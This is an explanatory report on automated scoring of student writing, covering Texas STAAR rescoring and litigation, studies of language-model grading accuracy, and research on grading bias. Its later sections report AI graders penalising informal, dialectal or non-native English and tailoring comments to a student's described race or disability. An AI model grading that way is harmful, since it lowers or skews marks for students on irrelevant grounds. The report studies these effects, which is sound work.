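The third-grade results are harder to explain away. In 2025, scores rose on 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted for rescoring, and nearly 40% of the scores rose by four points or more on a 10-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. Dallas superintendent Stephanie Elizalde asked, "What happened in third grade?"

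Careful selection alone probably does not explain the gap. If Dallas staff had read the essays of all the district's roughly 10,000 third graders and sent in only the most obviously underscored, nearly all of those scores would have risen. But in the same year, scores rose on only about 30% of the district's tests in other grades. Staff would have had to choose third-grade essays far more skillfully than the rest, and other districts would have had to do almost as well.

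Judging by the size of the increases, a large share of the Dallas essays may have started at zero. The 10-point scale doubles the rubric's points, so an essay that goes from zero to one point on each part gains four points. Starting at zero would also have made the essays easy for the district to find. Automatic zeros for very short or copied essays were more common in third grade than overall in spring 2024. Young children write short essays and borrow heavily from what they have just read, so a rule that works for tenth graders could be too strict for them.

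In that case the rules would be at fault, not the neural network, but the students would still have lost points. The people who rescored third-grade essays may also have been more lenient than the people who scored the training essays. A blind rescoring of randomly chosen third-grade essays, in which scores could go up or down, could distinguish between these explanations. The state already has people score a random sample of live answers, so it has most of the data it needs.

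### The price of an appeal

Dallas sent 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 3,523 came back unchanged. At $50 per unchanged test, that is about $176,000, or about $93 for every score that rose. Statewide, the roughly 51,000 unchanged tests in 2026 would have cost districts as much as $2.6 million if the state billed for all of them.

At Dallas's success rate, a parent who asks for one rescoring has about a two-in-three chance of losing $50, while a district can spread the cost over many students. Ben Jones, principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, told The Dallas Morning News that few parents at his school would take that risk, since most of its students come from low-income families. The district paid instead, sending in 59 tests from the school. Scores rose on 22 of them, and seven students went from failing their English test to passing it. One of the seven could stay in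 an athletics period with the basketball team, and another had room in her schedule for an Advanced Placement class.

The $50 fee also looks high next to the savings from having the engine score a reading test's three written answers, which are about $5 at most. A fee discourages speculative requests, and a careful rescoring presumably costs more than a routine first reading. But with a fee, whether a wrong score gets corrected depends partly on whether the student's district has money for appeals.

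Districts also have their own reasons to appeal. Texas gives every school and district a grade from A to F, based largely on STAAR results, and a school with five failing grades in a row can trigger a state takeover. Bot Mutiny notes that in 2026 rescoring helped lift four Dallas schools from a C to a B and one from a D to a C before the state published its ratings. The North East district reviewed its students' scores and requested no rescoring because it decided that doing so would not improve its scores or ratings.

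Slow rescoring can leave school ratings temporarily wrong. The Arlington district told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that a problem with its rescoring had made its 2025 ratings inaccurate. It appealed in September, arguing that writing scores from the engine alone were too low. Six schools moved up a letter grade and 38 others gained points without changing grade, according to CBS News Texas' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*.

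### The lawsuit

Five districts sued Texas education commissioner Mike Morath in August 2024, three days before the deadline for publishing that year's school ratings. Twenty-eight more joined on the morning of the hearing. Among other complaints, the Plaintiff School Districts' *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) accused Morath of introducing computer scoring without making sure the test was still valid and reliable. A Travis County judge blocked the ratings.

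The appeals court reversed that decision on July 3, 2025, and dismissed the case. Texas officials are immune from lawsuits like this one unless they act outside their legal authority. The judges noted that state law does not specify whether people or machines should score the test. The law requires an independent body to find the test valid and reliable, and a committee of testing experts that Morath appointed had done so.

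Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who studies testing and sits on that committee, testified that the engine predicts human scores better than a second human reader would. His testimony fits the state's agreement figures for short answers. The districts had blamed the engine for falling scores, but Ho told the court that the evidence pointed to "a real decline in achievement". The agency's director of testing cited a district where fifth-grade science scores fell by eight percentage points in 2024, and noted that those children had been in first grade when schools closed in spring 2020.

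Ho's argument is a good answer to the claim that low scores prove bad scoring, but a fall in achievement cannot explain why a person rescoring an essay gives it a higher score than the engine did. Chief Justice Scott Brister addressed rescoring separately, writing that it can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" He is correct about a single essay, since a third reader might agree with the engine. But Texas replaces the engine's score with the human one whenever a person rereads an answer, so under the state's own rules the human score counts as the right one.

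The districts lost mainly because they brought no testing expert. Their witnesses were administrators who described results that surprised them, and the judges held that this testimony could not outweigh 160 pages from the state's experts. The judges added that with more than three million tests, some odd results would occur by chance. Chance could explain a strange result in one school or on one question, but not why scores rose on 70% of a set of third-grade tests from across the state. The court was ruling on the 2024 tests and did not have the third-grade figure, which The Dallas Morning News published four weeks later.

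A dissenting judge would have let the agency release the ratings but given the districts some access to its records before deciding whether their case could continue. The majority thought the request was too broad because it covered years of scores broken down by school, district and type of student. But the records that could show whether the engine was unfair belong to the agency and its vendor, and an expert hired by the districts would have needed at least some of them to say anything useful.

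The ruling did not persuade the districts. "I consider two times a pattern," Elizalde said of the 2024 and 2025 rescoring results, though she wanted the engine changed, not necessarily dropped. Rinehart accepted that writing is hard to score precisely but objected that the rating system makes no allowance for error. Her complaint is stronger than the claim of bias because it holds even if the engine is as good as Ho says. Ordinary scoring error, by a person or the engine, could leave a school one point short of a B.

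### What Texas has changed since

By spring 2026, Texas was automatically rescoring essays for free when students were one point short of the next performance level. Some districts then paid to rescore essays by students just outside that range, and one told the Tribune it had submitted those two points short. Automatic rescoring removes the fee for the students who could gain most from one more point. It also moves results only upward, because nobody rereads the essays of students who passed by one point.

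A bill in the Texas House in July 2025 would have banned AI scoring of written answers, but the state was still using its scoring engine the following spring. Lawmakers are replacing STAAR with three shorter tests from the 2027–28 school year, according to The Dallas Express' *Texas STAAR Scores Show Math Gains as Reading Stalls*. If the new tests include as much writing, the state will have even more reason to score by machine, because teachers will want the results of one test before students take the next.

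Lawmakers also considered making it harder for districts to sue. *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right* (Cave, 2025), written for a Texas teachers' association, describes two 2025 bills that would have made districts put their legal fees in escrow. Their lawyers would have received the money only after winning the case and every appeal. Neither bill passed in that year's regular session.

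### Scoring errors that involved no AI

The largest Texas correction of 2026 resulted from overly rigid rules for marking reading questions that ask for a typed word, number or phrase, not from the engine. In September The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students had gained credit on these questions. An agency spokesperson gave the example of a student who types "ferst" when the answer is "first". Content experts reread the responses in an annual review of more than 1.6 million exams, and five districts and nine schools got higher ratings as a result.

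That review corrected about twice as many students' scores as all the rescoring requests that year. No district had to request or pay for it, and it reached students whose districts would not have appealed. The state could review third-grade essays that scored zero in the same way.

Mississippi dropped a testing vendor in 2024 after it scored thousands of state tests incorrectly. According to Mississippi Today's *Vendor scored thousands of state tests incorrectly, MDE finds* (2024), rescoring made 12 students in seven districts eligible to graduate. Their corrected scores were still below passing, but close enough that Mississippi let good class grades make up the difference. A small scoring error can matter a great deal to a student near a cutoff, whether or not AI caused it.

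Such errors are not new. In 2004 Kathleen Rhoades, a researcher at Boston College, told Education Week that human error in standardized testing had increased dramatically over the previous eight years, even before federal law required more testing. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that answers vanished that year from some online STAAR tests after students logged out or lost their connection, and that most of the affected exams belonged to special education students.

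The SAT error that became public in 2006 most resembles the Lowell case. Scanners misread some answer sheets from the October 2005 exam, partly because moisture had made the paper swell, and about 4,400 students received scores that were too low. The College Board, which owns the SAT, learned of the problem after two students asked for hand scoring. About 600 other students received scores that were too high, and the College Board let them keep the extra points.

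## How language models grade classwork and how well they agree with teachers

A language model that grades classwork usually has not been trained on the assignment, unlike a state's scoring engine. It grades from its prompt, the text that the teacher or the software sends it, and small changes to that text can change a student's grade.

### From essay to gradebook

Instructure made an AI grading tool generally available in its Canvas platform on April 18, 2026. According to Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader*, a teacher opens a student's essay and clicks "Auto-Evaluate", and the tool picks a rating and writes a comment for each line of the rubric. The teacher can change any of them, clear them all, or submit them as they are. Submitted grades go straight into the Canvas gradebook, according to MSU Denver's *Use SpeedGrader in Canvas*, and the student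 sees the evaluation labeled as AI-assisted. A teacher who uses ChatGPT directly has to paste in the essay and rubric and copy out the result.

The Canvas tool grades only what the rubric mentions. It does not check facts, judge whether a cited source is credible, or count words, so a history essay with invented dates could earn full marks for evidence. Students can also try to trick a grading tool into giving a higher score, and Instructure warns that its defenses against this are limited.

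Some tools put more into the prompt. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, built a grader and tested it on answers from the Massachusetts state test. Several of them work for Colleague AI, which makes AI tools for teachers. Their software sends the model one student's answer at a time, each time with the same question, official rubric, sample answers at different score points, and grading instructions. Sending answers separately matters because a language model's output depends on all the text it is given. If a teacher pastes a whole class's essays into one chat, a mediocre essay may score better because it follows three bad ones.

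The Texas engine picks the most likely of the possible scores, while a language model produces a score as part of a written reply, choosing each word or part of a word from likely continuations of the text so far. Most software makes that choice partly at random, so the same essay can get a 3 one day and a 4 the next. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but a teacher using an ordinary chat window cannot.

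### How closely the scores match human ones

Studies differ widely on how closely language models agree with human graders. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies. They recorded quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, for 38 of them, and the values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. States want at least 0.70. Some researchers reported dozens of results and others only their best. Most of the writing came from college or secondary students, and only three studies looked at elementary school.

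Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared three language models' scores with those of a trained professional on 541 essays about national parks and crabs, written by third and fourth graders in a US district in 2018. They also tested PEG, the modern version of Ellis Page's program, which had been trained on earlier essays on similar tasks. PEG reached a kappa of 0.76, and the best language model, GPT-4o, reached 0.72. Both exceed the 0.70 minimum, but neither comes within the usual 0.10 of the two human readers, who reached 0.91 on a sample of only 57 essays.

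More research covers older American students. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on nearly 25,000 essays from grades 6 to 10. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT and Llama models, without any special training, on essays from grades 7 to 10 and found fairly weak agreement with human scores. Tian and colleagues found substantial agreement on the Massachusetts math and science answers, but results in English varied.

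Researcher Tamara Tate's team had ChatGPT score 1,800 history and English essays by middle and high school students. Tate told The Hechinger Report in 2024 that ChatGPT was "probably as good as an average busy teacher", but not accurate enough for a high-stakes test or an essay that would affect a final grade.

The other recent tests used writing from abroad. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) used the newest models in this group to mark psychology assignments from three British universities. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used trial exams from Estonia, and *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) used real exams from Austria. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*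 (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, alone and in combination, on short written answers by German university students.

| Study | Whose writing | Models | Match with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Wilson | 541 essays, US grades 3–4 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa 0.60 to 0.72 with the best prompt |
| Kucia and colleagues | 24,728 essays, US grades 6–10 | Five Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS models | Kappa 0.26 to 0.60 with the full rubric |
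| Corsi and colleagues | 761 assignments, UK undergraduates | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | Kappa 0.28 to 0.61, by model and university |
| Karjus and colleagues | 1,545 essays, Estonian grades 9 and 12 | Five GPT and Gemini models | Average miss of 2.7 to 5.0 points out of 27 |
| Kubesch and colleagues | 101 Austrian school-leaving exams | Four open-weight models | Same final grade on 32.8% at most |
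| Baumartz and colleagues | 631 answers, German university students | 15 open-weight models | Best setup could replace one rater on 91 of 103 criteria |

The German result seems out of line with the others, probably in large part because of its rubric. Most of the 103 criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student named the most likely diagnosis. Checking whether an answer contains something is easier than judging the quality of a whole essay, which may also be why grading went better on Massachusetts math and science answers than on English ones. The standard for passing was also lower. A model passed if replacing one human rater with it left the raters agreeing as well as before. The researchers also had 523 combinations of model and prompt to choose from, so the best result may be partly luck.

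A model's success at one institution is also weak evidence that it will succeed at another. GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.28 at Manchester Metropolitan with the same prompt design. Manchester Met's marks are more spread out, which makes them harder to match, but Corsi and colleagues calculated that this accounted for only about an eighth of the gap in average error. The models marked Manchester Met work less accurately even among assignments with similar human marks. Perhaps the assignments were harder to judge, or perhaps the human marks there were less consistent. A vendor's accuracy figure is similarly weak evidence for a school district, since it comes from other students and teachers.

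### Choices that change the score

Showing the model some graded essays improves agreement most reliably. With Huang and Wilson's basic prompt, which included the rubric and told the model to reason step by step, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46. When they also described the grader's role and added five scored sample essays, its kappa rose to 0.72, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.30 to 0.69. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports that GPT-4o reached agreement of about 0.73 to 0.75 on middle and high school science writing with a rubric, sample answers and human oversight. Without that context and oversight, agreement fell to slightly worse than chance.

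The likely reason is that scoring standards are partly local. A rubric may give 3 points for "adequate development", but what counts as adequate for a fourth grader in October depends on what the teacher has taught and expects. A more capable model would also need to be given this information. Alex Rainey, the teacher in Chico, took a sensible approach by uploading samples of her own feedback.

Graded samples can also mislead a model. Llama 3.3, the only usable model of the four that Kubesch and colleagues tried, matched the final grade on Austrian exams 20.8% of the time without samples, about as often as random guessing among five grades would. Adding the most similar graded exam raised this to 30.8%, but adding seven did no better than adding one. When the researchers showed it one exam at each grade, its grades were too low if the samples ran from best to worst and too high if the order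 was reversed.

A longer rubric improves agreement less dependably. Kucia and colleagues compared a prompt that only named what to score with one that gave the full rubric. The full rubric raised the best model's kappa from 0.53 to 0.60 for a single overall score on the US essays, but lowered the best kappa from 0.32 to 0.24 for six separate scores on essays by English learners. In the British study, the university's full rubric helped none of the three models and made Gemini's marks noticeably worse.

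Specific wording in a rubric may matter more than length. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System for Handwritten University Exams* (2026) summarizes a test in which ChatGPT scored medical students' short answers about 0.4 points too high on a 5-point scale. A rubric that the researchers wrote for each question removed the excess. University marking criteria tend to describe good work in general, which a model has already read about many times. Having the model write the rubric is a poor substitute. University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025) describes a test in which the model Mixtral wrote its own rubrics for middle school science answers and graded quickly but relied on shortcuts.

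Teachers also have to choose between one overall score and several. The models in Kucia and colleagues' study did much better on overall scores, but the essays with six scores came from different students, so the results are not directly comparable. *AI as Essay Grader*, a Technical University of Munich summary of a comparison between models and teachers, reports that GPT-4 often gave an essay nearly the same score on every criterion, based on a general impression. A student with lively ideas and poor punctuation would learn little from such scores. Karjus and colleagues dealt with this by submitting each essay nine times, asking about one criterion each time. Grading the whole set of ninth-grade essays this way with GPT-4.1 cost about $20, or under three cents per essay.

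Larger and newer models don't reliably agree more closely with human graders. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, agreed with human scorers slightly less than the version with 70 billion. In the British study, the best-performing model varied by university and measure. Corsi and colleagues scored their assignments in March 2026, and models released since then may do better. In Estonia, though, GPT-4.1's scores were further from the human graders' scores than those of the older GPT-4o.

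Averaging repeated runs of one model removes the random part of its error, but removing its systematic errors requires scores from models that make different ones. If three models made equally large but unrelated errors, averaging their scores would cut the typical error by 42%. If the errors correlate at ρ, the typical error of the average is √((1 + 2ρ)/3) times that of one model. Corsi and colleagues found correlations of 0.90 to 0.93, partly because they compared every model with the same human mark. At 0.9 the formula gives 0.97, a reduction of only 3%. The average of their three models was about as good as the best single model at each university, so averaging is still useful to a school that doesn't know which model is best for its students.

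### Errors that recur

Language models tend to bunch their scores in the middle. In the British study, when human marks for two assignments were 10 points apart, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. The models gave about 12 points more than people did to assignments that people marked below 50 out of 100, and about 12 points fewer to those that people marked 70 or above, the top class of degree. Any second marker would shrink the gaps somewhat. If two people's marks have the same spread and correlate at 0.6, a 10-point gap in one person's marks predicts a 6-point gap in the other's, a reduction about half as large as the models'.

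In a CalMatters article that KQED republished, Jen Roberts of San Diego called the grading tool Writable "very accurate" for average students, but said it sometimes scored strong students too low and struggling ones too high. Scoring struggling students too high may be the more harmful mistake, because few parents complain about a C that should have been a D, and the student may miss out on extra help.

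Bunching is also hard to fix. Corsi and colleagues told the models to avoid it, which helped none of them and made Claude less accurate. They then tried stretching the models' marks after grading to match the spread of human ones. For Claude, this raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.49 but increased the average error from 6.7 points to 7.6, because stretching the marks also stretches the errors. A vendor could present this as an improvement by advertising only the kappa.

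Models differ in how harshly they grade. On the Estonian ninth-grade essays, where the human average was 16 points out of 27, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3.7 points lower on average and GPT-4.1 scored 1.7 higher. On the twelfth-grade essays, GPT-4.1 scored 4.7 points too high, and a prompt telling it not to be lenient reduced the excess by only 0.4 points. The open-weight models that Kucia and colleagues tested graded grammar and conventions especially harshly. Mathew and colleagues found that models graded short, thin essays leniently and long essays with small mistakes harshly.

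Consistently grading too high or too low is the easiest fault to correct, because a teacher can grade a few essays by hand and add or subtract the average difference. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks in the British study reduced its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. Kucia and colleagues found that a handful of essays is often enough to detect harsh grading of grammar, but detecting consistently high or low scores for ideas or organization usually takes many more.

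Models also reward surface features that human markers mostly ignore. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as word count, vocabulary and sentence complexity. The human marks tracked five of them, while the models' combined mark tracked 20. In the Munich comparison, GPT-4 favored polished language and neat formatting, while the teachers cared more about the logic of the plot. A student who expresses good ideas in plain or nonstandard English could lose points this way.

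Language models grade fairly consistently when developers turn down the randomness in their output. Corsi and colleagues had each model score 165 assignments five times, and 87% to 99% of the assignments, depending on the model, received the same degree class every time. Even the least consistent model varied on only about one assignment in eight, though the students affected would still have a fair complaint.

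Changing the model can shift a whole class's scores. GPT-4.1 gave the same Estonian ninth-grade essays an average of 1.25 points more than GPT-4o did, nearly 5% of the total. If a vendor switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 between two assignments, a class would appear to have improved even if its writing had not. New Jersey told bidders to limit such changes to its test-scoring engine, but the vendor of a classroom tool can switch models at any time, and the teacher may never find out.

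### How much two teachers disagree

All the figures so far use a human score as the correct answer, but human markers disagree considerably with each other. Corsi and colleagues cite research on British psychology degrees in which the correlation between first and second markers on compulsory courses ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best model at Cambridge reached 0.67, well within that range. At the other two universities, the models reached between 0.34 and 0.46, which is below the range.

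Two experts grade each essay in Estonia's graduation exam, and a third steps in when their scores differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third grader. Of the 96 students who appealed that year, 60% got a higher score. In Huang and Wilson's study, two professional graders, trained and monitored by their employer, scored essays by third and fourth graders on a scale from 6 to 30. They gave the same total only 28% of the time and came within a point of each other 63% of the time.

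Classroom teachers rarely train together on a shared rubric, so two of them in the same school probably disagree more than that. Roberts argues that software may sometimes be the fairer grader, since a teacher can mark down a student who was annoying in class that week. This is a reasonable case for using a model. Its scores are flawed, but many students could have them the next day instead of waiting three weeks for a teacher's score that is also flawed.

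Different models tend to make the same grading errors. All three models in the British study erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with about 19% if their errors had been independent. A student whose writing one model underrates may therefore be underrated in every class that uses AI grading, even if the products come from different companies. With human grading, a student who has a strict teacher this year may have a lenient one next year. A teacher also knows what the class has covered, but a model has that information only if the prompt includes it.

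### Faster feedback and better writing

Teachers who like these tools mostly praise the quick feedback. Roberts said that it let her assign more writing, and that students who would have been struggling with a paragraph a year earlier were getting to full essays sooner. Rainey said that work that used to take hours now took less than an hour. Without quick feedback, she said, a teacher can assign more writing but "kids have nothing to grow from". Chad Hemmelgarn, a high school English teacher in Bexley, Ohio, told Education Week (2025) that he runs early drafts through AI so that students can revise before handing in the final copy. This avoids most of the problems with scores, since a wrong comment on a draft harms the student much less than a wrong grade.

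Controlled studies mostly suggest that automated feedback improves revisions. ASCD's *How effective is AI in giving writing feedback* describes a 2023 analysis that pooled 20 studies with about 2,800 high school and college students and found a medium-sized benefit. Because the analysis dates from 2023, most of those students probably used older software, not language models.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 354 undergraduates in an introductory economics course. A tool drafted comments on each student's essay, and teaching assistants used the drafts in writing their feedback. Other students got feedback from teaching assistants working without the tool, and the groups switched for the next assignment. Students revised their essays better when the feedback drew on AI drafts. The gain was about equal to moving from the 50th to the 70th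 percentile, according to the University of Michigan's *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential*. The trial is strong evidence for AI working with a person, but weaker evidence about teachers who pass on the model's comments unread. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* also cites evidence that errors in AI feedback hurt learning.

The closest evidence for younger students is a randomized trial cited in the same paper, in which middle schoolers who got AI feedback revised better and felt more motivated than those who got none. No feedback is a weak comparison, but a realistic one for a teacher with 180 students. Leanlab Education's *Writing Gains at Scale* reports that students who practiced with Quill, a writing tool that gives feedback but no grades, gained 18.3 percentage points on a skills test, while a comparison group gained 11.5. Unless the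 study assigned practice at random, some of that difference may come from more enthusiastic teachers or schools.

None of these results depends on the machine's score being right, which fits how teachers see the tools. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a pilot of Colleague AI's grader with 19 teachers, who valued its comments but distrusted its scores for final grades. Tian and colleagues found similar views among teachers and students. But relying on the comments while distrusting the scores is risky, because Mathew and colleagues found that a model gives more praise to the essays it scores higher. A weak essay that gets too high a score will probably also get too much praise, leaving the student with less reason to revise it.

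The benefit also depends on what schools do with the time saved. Jeff Freitas, president of the California Federation of Teachers, told CalMatters he worried that administrators would use AI grading to justify larger classes. Roberts used the time she saved to assign more essays and help struggling students, which she could not do if the district gave her another 30 students.

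## How grading bias is measured and what studies find

A grading tool can match human scores well on average and still score some students too low. English learners are a small share of most schools, so a tool could score many of them wrongly with little effect on its overall agreement. Researchers look for such errors with group comparisons, matched comparisons and altered-answer tests.

### Three ways to test for unfair scoring

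In a group comparison, researchers check whether a group of students gets lower scores from the machine than from people. Suppose people give English learners' essays an average of 2.4, the machine gives them 2.2, and the standard deviation of the scores is 1.0. The standardized mean difference is (2.2 − 2.4) / 1.0 = −0.20. If every machine error is one point too low, one English learner in five loses a point. The difference is larger than the 0.15 limit that vendors usually apply to all students together.

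The figure for all students can hide this gap. If English learners wrote 10% of the essays and the machine was right on average about everyone else, the overall difference would be only −0.02. The result also depends on which spread of scores the difference is divided by. Casabianca and colleagues note that analysts may use the spread of the human scores or a pooled spread. If English learners' scores have a spread of 0.7, dividing by that spread makes the same gap −0.29, so a vendor that divides by the wider spread of all students' scores will report a smaller gap.

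In a matched comparison, researchers take essays that people scored the same and check whether the machine's scores differ by group. This helps avoid counting real differences in writing as bias, but it can also find bias where there is none, because human scores depend partly on luck. If one group writes better on average, its essays that got a 3 are more likely to have had a harsh reader, while a weaker group's essays that got a 3 are more likely to have had a generous one. An accurate machine would therefore score the stronger group's essays slightly higher, which could be mistaken for bias.

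In an altered-answer test, researchers change something that should not affect the score, such as the dialect, the spelling or the student's name, and have the machine score the original and altered answers. Any consistent difference in scores must come from the change. Agreeing on what should not affect the score is difficult. Spelling, for example, is irrelevant to most science answers, but an essay rubric may give points for it.

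### Human scores as the yardstick

Group and matched comparisons treat the human score as correct, but human scorers have biases too. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) summarizes research showing that teachers, especially White teachers, tend to overpraise minority students' work and hold back criticism. It also cites studies that found teachers expect less of English learners and students with learning disabilities.

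An engine trained on biased human scores learns the bias, then passes a check that compares its scores with the human ones. If human scorers give one group's essays 0.2 points less than they deserve, an engine that copies them shows no gap, while an engine that scores the group fairly shows a gap of +0.2 and looks too generous. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study of a writing test in which the software added no bias of its own against English learners but reproduced the human scorers' bias.

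Altered-answer tests avoid this problem because they compare the machine with itself.

### The same answer in a different style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer three ways while trying to keep its content the same. One version had grammar errors, one used informal language ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides"), and one used phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, graded all the answers from 1 to 10. In the prompt, the researchers told the models not to take off points for grammar, spelling, informal language or nonstandard English.

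Both models took off points anyway when grading essays:

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Scores for programming hardly changed. In mathematics, the only reliable penalty was the 0.4 points Qwen took off for non-native phrasing. Graders can easily recognize a correct equation in any style, but they have difficulty separating an essay's argument from its wording. All the original answers were good, though, so the experiment does not cover half-right mathematics answers, where a grader has to work out what the student meant.

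The experiment shows that an instruction to ignore style is not enough. The instruction may still have helped, because the researchers did not run the test without it. A bigger weakness is that no outside readers graded the altered essays. Slang can make an argument less precise, so human graders might also have taken off a point, but it is hard to believe that they would have taken off nearly two after being told to ignore style.

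Two other studies suggest where such penalties come from, although neither tested grading. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training to teach it what people prefer. These models often scored text in African American Language below matching text in mainstream English, and their scores matched human preferences less well for text in the dialect. A chatbot trained with them would learn to treat the dialect as worse writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight models tended to switch to standard English when continuing a passage written in the dialect, especially after sentence structures such as "ain't nobody".

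The newest models in these studies also respond to style. Corsi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rewarded language features in British students' work more strongly than the human markers did. The researchers did not test whether this lowered any group's marks.

### Writers of 11 first languages

The largest recent study of first-language bias, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), used 12,100 essays from 2006 and 2007 written for the TOEFL, an English test that many foreign applicants to universities take. Speakers of 11 languages wrote 1,100 essays per language. Gayed scored the essays with a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 that had been trained further on 480 scored essays. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL, has published only the band (low, medium or high) that its human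 raters gave each essay, so Gayed compared the model's scores within each band.

Within every band, essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Among essays that people had put in the low band, the model moved 52% of the European group's to a higher band, but only 34% of the East Asian group's.

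Gayed could not tell whether this was bias. The medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and German writers' essays may have been mostly near the top of it. The results by language support that explanation. Human raters put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of Japanese speakers'. Across all 11 languages, the model scored groups more generously when raters had put more of their essays in the high band, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. An accurate model would produce this pattern if the bands hid real differences between groups, but so would a model that shared the raters' biases. ETS could narrow the question by releasing the raters' original scores.

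Kucia and colleagues found a much larger gap on 6,482 essays by English learners, each with six scores from 1 to 5. With a short prompt, their best model scored grammar an average of 1.04 points lower than people did. The human grammar scores had a standard deviation of 0.69, so the standardized difference is about −1.5, ten times the usual limit. For cohesion, or how well the ideas connect, it was only −0.18. The researchers think the model gave more weight to formal correctness, while people were lenient if the message was clear. All of the writers were English learners, so the study doesn't show whether the model would grade native speakers' grammar just as harshly.

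### Whether models recognize who wrote an essay

A model could be biased even if it is told nothing about the student, because writing can reveal a person's background. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o about 5,600 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. In separate sessions, the model scored each essay, guessed the writer's gender, and guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker.

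GPT-4o declined to guess the writer's gender for all but about 8% of essays, and its scores showed little gender bias. It guessed language background for almost every essay and was right about 82% of the time. Always guessing "native" would have been right more often, because on average about 92% of the writers on each topic were native speakers. The model did better than that on only one of the six topics, where a quarter of the writers were non-native.

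The scoring errors are more worrying. When GPT-4o had correctly guessed the writer's background, its scores differed from human scores by about 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native writers, on a six-point scale. When it had guessed wrongly or had not guessed, its scores were slightly more accurate for non-native writers. Yang and colleagues also tested whether scores ran too high or too low for either group, and found a difference when the guess was correct. They do not say which group it favored, so the results do not show that non-native writers lost points.

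It also doesn't show that the model scored writers differently because it recognized them as non-native. The essays the model identified correctly were probably those with the most obviously non-native English, and they may be harder to score. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to edit out the features that mark the English as non-native and score the essays again.

Studies from before 2025 gave mixed results on older models. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison in which three scoring models each had different biases by gender, race or income, and a 2023 study in which GPT-4's scoring did not differ much by gender or first language. These mixed results are a reason to test each model separately.

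### When the prompt describes the student

Some teachers add a line or two about the student to the prompt, hoping for better comments, and classroom software can add similar details from student records. Researchers can easily run an altered-answer test on these prompts by keeping the essay the same and changing only the description.

There is little evidence on bias in scores. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research on AI in education, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5, now several generations old, gave identical writing different scores when the prompt changed the student's race or social class. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) includes a demonstration in which a GPT model gave a third grader's essay a lower score when "White" was changed to "Black" in the prompt. The demonstration used only one essay, and the difference could be ordinary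 variation between runs.

The evidence on written comments is much stronger. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders. Each model commented on each essay several times, with only one sentence about the student changed. The researchers then compared how often words appeared in the comments.

The models commented differently on identical essays depending on how the prompt described the student. For students described as English learners, the comments focused on spelling, verb tenses and capital letters, and used words such as "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" less often. For those described as having a learning disability, the models suggested shorter sentences and simpler wording. Comments for students described as Black had more praise and more about personal experience, and one urged a student to write about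 community service empowering "young Black leaders". Comments for students described as White called for better evidence and a clearer argument.

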